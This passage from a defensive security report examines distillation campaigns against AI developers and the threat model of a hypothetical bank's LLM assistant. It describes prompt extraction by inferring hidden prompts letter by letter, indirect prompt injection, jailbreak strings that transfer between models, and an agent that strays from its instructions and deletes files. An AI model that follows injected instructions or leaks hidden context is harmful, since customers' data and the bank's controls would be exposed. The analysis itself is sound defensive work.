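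Measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science, which are easy to distil, but that may be because their developers concentrated on commercially useful skills.

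White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April 2026 that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he expected companies that rely on distillation to struggle as defences improved. These claims are in tension with the agencies' later description of distillation as the core of Chinese development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's disclosures nor the government's measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The public evidence supports the claim that distillation contributed to particular skills in some models, but not that Chinese companies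 owe most of their progress to it.

### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the protections that stop people using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. This is a reasonable expectation, because some protections are separate programs that check prompts and answers, and training a student on the teacher's answers does not copy those programs. A distiller also chooses the prompts and can remove every refusal from the training data. OpenAI adds that reasoning traces have not passed through the safeguards it applies to visible answers, so a student trained on them may learn material that the teacher's visible answers would have left out.

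Some evidence suggests that the resulting models are less safe. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models with a common technique for getting around refusals. The most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not that distillation was the cause, because a laboratory that trained a model entirely on its own and spent little on safety could get the same result.

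A student model trained on its teacher's refusals can also learn to refuse. Anthropic's own evidence shows that distillation can transfer restrictions. The company reported that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from those subjects. The loss of safeguards is therefore a likely result of what the distiller chooses to copy and add, not an unavoidable effect of distillation.

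### Detecting coordinated accounts

The three agencies recommend looking for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. CNAS groups the clues into what the customer asks, who the customer appears to be, where the requests come from, and how usage changes over time. Resellers can disguise all of these except what the customer asks, because the prompt has to reach the model.

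Several large campaigns have been detected, but often only after millions of exchanges. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Honest customers can also look suspicious. For example, a start-up that has just automated its customer service will go from no use to heavy, repetitive use overnight.

When fraudulent accounts are rare, most alarms can be false, as with rare topics in encrypted traffic. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts will be honest. Looking for groups of accounts that behave alike reduces this problem, because honest customers seldom send thousands of versions of the same prompt in coordination with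 strangers.

Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most, so genuine students and small companies now face more obstacles too. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and making AI products easy to use.

### Sharing intelligence

If a company spreads its requests over several providers, each provider sees only part of the campaign. If the company reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic may see almost nothing, because Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts or answers with the model's developer. Businesses pay for that promise, and a rule requiring Amazon to hand over the text would weaken the promise for every customer.

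CNAS proposes that companies exchange account indicators and hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, which lets two companies find matching prompts without showing each other the wording. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already passes information between its members, and OpenAI used it to share details of the July campaign. The law is unsettled, and companies worry that cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law and that the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers, could apply even to technical indicators.

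### Altering answers to suspects

The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. A distiller will open another account if the first is closed, but may not notice slightly worse answers. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation without degrading them for legitimate customers, but it reported no results.

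This works only if the distiller doesn't notice the altered answers. The agencies report that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller who grades every answer, or compares answers from several accounts, could throw out the altered ones.

This defence also carries the greatest risk for honest customers. A customer whose account is closed by mistake can appeal, but one who receives a subtly worse answer may use it in a contract or software without noticing. With the detector in the example above, the provider would alter answers for 100,000 honest accounts. It could limit the harm by altering only style or level of detail, never facts or working code, though such changes would probably also do less damage to a student model. Quality checks would also be harder to interpret, because a customer who noticed a change could not tell whether the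 provider had updated the model or suspected them.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI published the most specific evidence for protecting reasoning traces in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. According to O'Shei's account of it, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), attacks on reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates applied to July's 16,000 attempts, successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. For attacks on reasoning about the current prompt, a machine-written summary by DoNews, *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), gives a drop in the success rate from 22.9% to 0.9%.

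OpenAI got these results by training the models to resist such requests, checking outputs for leaked reasoning, and tying each trace to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API now discards the reasoning that followed. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, so they show resistance to the attacks it tried and may not hold for others.

OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries. This supports hiding the exact text, but it does not show how much either group gained from distillation, because both learned from a teacher. Hiding traces also does not stop anyone from training on final answers. DeepSeek reportedly worked around the lack of traces by asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

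O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise AI agents. A trace is not always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A customer who sees only a summary may not discover the problem until the agent has deleted files. OpenAI can still monitor the full traces, but it doesn't know what each customer wanted the agent to do.

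### Contracts, criminal law and new legislation

OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models with permission. The campaigns broke the American companies' terms of use, but these are contracts, which are hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that signed up under a false name. The methods of access may be more serious legally than the distillation. CNAS considers that using fraudulent credentials could amount to wire fraud and violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

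In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. Customers had used the models to make sexual deepfakes. Microsoft named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, but CNAS notes that such resellers often operate where enforcement is uneven and can start again under a new name.

The US Commerce Department does not currently treat answers delivered through an API as an item subject to export controls. Adding a Chinese laboratory to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, might therefore not stop an American company from answering the laboratory's prompts.

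Congress and the White House began to act in April 2026. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to identify and punish those responsible for such campaigns. The next day, in a memorandum, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". According to ASIS International, the White House planned to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The September advisory carried out part of that plan.

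CNAS wants the president to go further and declare a national emergency, which would allow the government to bar American companies from serving designated foreign ones. It recommends starting with the resellers and imposing full financial sanctions on the Chinese laboratories only if they continue their distillation campaigns. It also wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share technical indicators. This would remove a legal doubt with little harm to customers.

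Other observers doubt that such measures will work. Lawfare dismissed the April memorandum as "governmental fist-shaking", and Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was also doubtful in July. Sanctions would be easiest to apply to companies with business in the United States, such as Alibaba, and hardest to small resellers. They also cannot take back answers that a laboratory has already collected. Once the laboratory has trained an open model on those answers, anyone can distil that model without sending a prompt to an American company.

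## What these attacks change for an organisation that deploys generative AI

The distillation campaigns targeted companies that develop models. Most organisations that use generative AI rent a model from one of those companies, so they lose little if someone copies the model's design. They would lose much more if someone extracted their own data.

### A constructed example: a bank's assistant

A hypothetical retail bank rents a language model that runs on the supplier's servers. The bank has fine-tuned the model on 200,000 past emails between customers and staff. A system prompt sets the assistant's tone, the refunds it may offer and the cases it must pass to a person. For each question, a search program finds relevant documents, such as product terms or the customer's statements, and adds them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). Customers log in to the bank's app and see the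 replies as streamed text, without token probabilities.

| Asset | Who would want it | Attack | Access needed | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's architecture | The supplier's rivals | Architecture inference | Log-probabilities and response times from the supplier's API | The supplier |
| The fine-tuned behaviour | Rival banks, fraudsters | Distillation | Many text answers | The bank |
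| The emails used for fine-tuning | Identity thieves, rival banks | Training-data extraction, membership inference | Text answers; probabilities help | Customers, then the bank |
| The system prompt | Rival banks, attackers planning something else | Prompt extraction | A chat session | The bank |
| Customers' questions | Eavesdroppers | Traffic analysis | A view of the encrypted traffic | Customers |
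| The retrieved documents | Fraudsters | Direct requests, prompt injection | A chat session, or a way to add text to a document | Customers and the bank |

The supplier's rivals have no reason to go through the bank, because they can buy access to the supplier's API, which may return more than the bank's app. MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* notes that a product built on a model may reveal details of the model in logs or metadata, so the bank could reveal the model's name. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* points out that applications built on the same rented model share its weaknesses, so an attacker who knows the name can practise on the supplier's API before attacking the bank's app.

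A rival that copied the assistant's behaviour would mostly learn how the bank words its emails. A copy would be worth much more if the assistant also approved loans, because a fraudster could test invented applications on it until one passed, and the bank would never see the failed attempts.

An attacker could learn about the bank from the fine-tuned model without recovering a single email. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of emails that concern missed payments. A rival could use that figure to judge the health of the bank's loans. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes property inference attacks on several types of model, and some of these attacks needed only the predicted label. It also reports that differential privacy failed to prevent such attacks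 in several studies. To check whether the model leaks individual emails, the bank could add a few invented ones to the training data before fine-tuning and test whether the model reproduces them.

A thief might get the emails more easily without using the model. nccdavid (2024) warns in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, published by the security firm NCC Group, that organisations may guard training data less strictly than the original records. If the bank left its training file in a badly protected storage account, a thief could read all 200,000 emails word for word.

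Hiding the model's text would not fully protect the system prompt. Suppose the bank used a model to sort complaints and told customers only "accepted" or "referred". nccdavid explains that an attacker may be able to make that result depend on one letter of the hidden prompt. Each result can halve the remaining possibilities, so the attacker needs at most five results to find one letter out of 26, or about 5,000 for a prompt of 1,000 letters. The attacker would need more in practice, because models make mistakes. The bank should therefore keep passwords and access keys out of the prompt.

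An ordinary customer is more likely to extract the retrieved documents than anything else, because the prompt contains the documents' full text. Vassilev and colleagues note that a user may be able to get a passage word for word just by asking, even if the application is only meant to summarise it.

When a bank's chatbot uses a search program to add customer statements to the model's prompt, what a customer can extract depends on where the bank checks permissions. If the program can open every customer's statements, and the system prompt tells the model to discuss only those of the person logged in, other people's statements may end up in the prompt. A customer who gets the model to ignore its instructions can then read them. If the program searches only files that this customer is allowed to open, the prompt contains nobody else's statements, so no request can extract them.

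Someone without an account may still be able to attack a language model by hiding instructions in a document it reads, such as an email or web page. A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instructions. This is called indirect prompt injection. If the model can also send messages, the instructions could make it send a customer's details to the attacker.

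### Whether knowing the architecture helps an attacker

The bank might still worry that someone who knew the supplier's architecture could attack the assistant more effectively. They could build a better substitute model, on which to prepare attacks before trying them on the real one. They could also estimate which requests cost the bank most, or choose an attack method that suits the design. On the last point, MITRE's *Discover AI Model Family* states that knowing a model's general family can help an attacker tailor an attack.

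The best measurement of the first advantage comes from the 2017 experiment on image classifiers. Knowing the target's design family made about a fifth of the doctored images that would have failed succeed, a real but small gain.

Attackers have succeeded against language models without knowing their width or depth. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers with full access to open-weight models found strings of text that made those models comply with requests they should refuse. The same strings worked on other models, including closed ones whose design the researchers did not know. An attacker who wants a closer substitute for the target model can train one on its answers, using any architecture. These results don't rule out some extra benefit from knowing the width or depth.

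An attacker also doesn't need to know the model's architecture to estimate what a request costs the bank, because the supplier publishes its prices. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, a request that made it write 10,000 tokens would cost 10 cents, and a million such requests would cost $100,000. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, calls running up a bill this way "denial of wallet" in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The bank can prevent it by capping the total cost of each customer's requests, which doesn't require keeping anything secret.

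The argument about choosing a method is stronger for attacks that copy a network's weights by solving equations, since most of them require the attacker to know the architecture. If someone made these attacks work on large language models, suppliers would have a much better reason to hide a model's width and depth.

The stronger attacks that Vassilev and colleagues warn of depend on the weights as well as the architecture. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the answer. An attacker can't do this knowing only that a model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

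In its 2026 list of risks, OWASP advises developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). Hidden context includes system prompts and other hidden text. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a system works. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key.

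The principle applies only partly to language models. A good cipher stays secure even when attackers know exactly how it works, but no known language model reliably withstands an attacker who has its weights, so keeping the weights secret does add protection. There is much less reason to think that hiding the model's width and depth does.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, width and depth. If keeping these details secret protected the organisations using a model, users of open-weight models should suffer more attacks. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which summarises a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches, reports similar rates of AI incidents in open-source and outside-vendor deployments. This is weak evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways and the survey left out organisations without a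 breach. Still, the bank has little reason to pay a supplier more for keeping a model's architecture secret.

### How NIST, OWASP and MITRE classify the attacks

A bank that checks its assistant against a standard list of threats may not find architecture inference on it. The table shows where architecture inference and two related attacks appear in three widely used references.

| Attack | NIST | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS |
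|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring the architecture | Model extraction | Unbounded consumption, under side-channel attacks only | Nearest match: Discover AI Model Family |
| Copying the model's behaviour | Model extraction | Unbounded consumption | Extract AI Model |
| Reconstructing training data | Data reconstruction or data extraction | Sensitive information disclosure | Invert AI Model |

NIST's index of attacks on generative models omits model extraction, although a diagram includes it and the text describes how researchers measured the width of OpenAI's models in 2024. Anyone who used the index as a checklist would miss model extraction.

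OWASP groups model copying with attempts to overload a service, because both involve more requests than the provider intended to allow. This makes sense for distillation, which takes a very large number of answers, but less sense for architecture inference. Researchers measured the width of OpenAI's babbage model for $2, and a limit on usage would probably not have stopped them. OWASP's advice to restrict logit bias and log-probabilities is better than its classification, because those restrictions do make the width harder to measure.

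OWASP's 2026 edition moved unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) attributes the rise to the resources and money needed to deal with the problem, so the rise is not evidence that model theft has become more common. OWASP also replaced "system prompt leakage" with the broader "hidden context exposure", which, according to Invicti, includes descriptions of the tools a model can use and policy documents that a search adds to the prompt.

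MITRE's closest category to architecture inference covers only a model's general family and doesn't mention width, depth or parameter count. It also includes finding the family in public documentation, which is hardly an attack. MITRE treats this knowledge as preparation for a further attack, while Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, count its loss as a privacy compromise in itself. MITRE's view suits the bank better, because the bank doesn't own the architecture and would be harmed only if someone used the knowledge in a further attack. The supplier has a trade secret to protect, so NIST's view suits it better.

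### How the risk compares with other routes into an organisation

Two annual studies indicate how attackers usually get in. The first, by the American telecommunications company Verizon, covers breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) gives its main percentages. IBM publishes the second, a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation. The survey figures below come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) and from *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the law firm Baker Donelson's summary of the next edition.

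| Route or target | Share of breaches | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | 31% | Verizon, 2026 |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | Verizon, 2026 |
| Phishing | 16% | IBM, 2025 |
| AI models or applications | 13% | IBM, 2025 |
| AI models or applications | 21% | IBM, 2026 |

The rows overlap because someone who steals a password may use it to reach an AI application. The two studies also classify breaches differently, so the proportions are only rough.

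None of them counts attacks through a model's outputs separately. In IBM's 2026 sample, such attacks account for at most 21% of breaches, the share that involved AI at all, and probably much less. IBM found that the causes of AI breaches often included compromised APIs connected to the model, vulnerable applications and misconfigured cloud services. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that the most common cause in the 2025 survey, at 30%, was a compromised supplier of apps, APIs or plug-ins.

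IBM reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach in 2026 lacked proper access controls for their AI. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40% used access controls on AI models and data, which leaves about 60% without them. If the two questions measured the same thing, the higher rate among breached organisations suggests that weak controls raise the risk of a breach.

Model inversion had the highest average cost of any attack on AI in the survey, at $6.07 million, compared with $5.89 million for prompt injection and $4.99 million for breaches of all kinds. This average doesn't show how common inversion is, and it may rest on only a few cases, because only about 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI breach of any type. The victims' industries could also explain the high cost. Baker Donelson reports that the average breach in the financial sector cost $6.29 million, so $6.07 million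 would be slightly below average for a financial firm.

Victims may also have trouble recognising inversion. The questions an attacker uses to extract a customer's address from a fine-tuned model may look much like ordinary ones, and the address could have leaked in other ways. Surveys could therefore miss some attacks and mislabel others.

Prompt injection is similarly hard to count. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases for its 2026 list and could classify 6,639 of them. By number of incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP still ranked it first, because a vote by security practitioners counted for three-quarters of the score. OWASP says few successful attacks reach the databases because security teams work hard to prevent them. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the danger.

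Sensitive information disclosure ranked second in both the vote and the incidents. Typically, according to Infosecurity Magazine, users accidentally enter confidential data that the model later reveals to others. Employees can cause a similar loss through shadow AI, the use of AI tools without their employer's approval. Baker Donelson reports that the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. The bank may therefore lose more customer data through staff who paste it into an unapproved chatbot than through attackers who extract it from the assistant.

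These figures do not count stolen weights separately either. In the best-known case, in 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers and someone posted them online, so nobody had to reconstruct the models by querying them. A thief who took the bank's fine-tuned weights could search them for customers' emails without the bank seeing any queries. The bank should therefore ask how the supplier stores those weights and who can copy them.

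The clearest large-scale attacks through outputs are the distillation campaigns, which targeted developers. For the bank, the evidence favours spending first on ordinary access controls, including those on the assistant. Software needs its own accounts and keys to reach other systems, and Baker Donelson reports that only 46% of surveyed organisations secured these within their AI systems. nccdavid recommends treating the model as a potential attacker and denying it access to anything an attacker should not have. For the bank, that means giving the assistant only the permissions of the customer it is serving.

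### What each API feature leaks

The bank can offer its customers fewer features than it gets from the supplier. This limits what outsiders can learn about the fine-tuned model, which they can reach only through the app unless they steal the bank's access key. They can still study the supplier's original model through the supplier's API.

An organisation loses almost nothing by removing a feature that nobody uses. For example, a bank customer asking about an overdraft has no use for log-probabilities, but the bank's developers may need them to test the assistant. The bank can keep such features for internal use and leave them out of the app.

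| Feature | What it can leak | What removing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias together with log-probabilities | The exact width and a version of the output matrix | Developers lose either fine control over word choice or a measure of confidence |
| One log-probability per token | A rough estimate of the width | Developers can't measure confidence or easily detect a changed model |
| Long rankings of possible tokens | The model's identity and an approximate output matrix | Little, if the API still ranks the top few |
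| Choice of temperature | Rare tokens, which make the width easier to estimate | Developers can't make answers more varied or more predictable |
| Prompt delivery of the first token | A rough estimate of the depth, if the width is known | Every user waits longer |
| Streaming | The topic of a conversation, and sometimes its text, to an eavesdropper | At 50 tokens a second, users wait 10 seconds for a 500-token answer |
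| Visible reasoning | Valuable training material for a rival model | Users can't see why an AI agent took an action |
| Fine-tuning by customers | Memorised text that the original model would refuse to reproduce | Customers can't adapt the model to their work |
| Quotations from retrieved documents | The documents' exact wording | Users can't check an answer against its source |
| The model's name and version | Which known weaknesses to try | Developers can't track updates, while attackers may still identify the model from its answers |
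| Text answers | Memorised records, the system prompt and material for distillation | The whole service |
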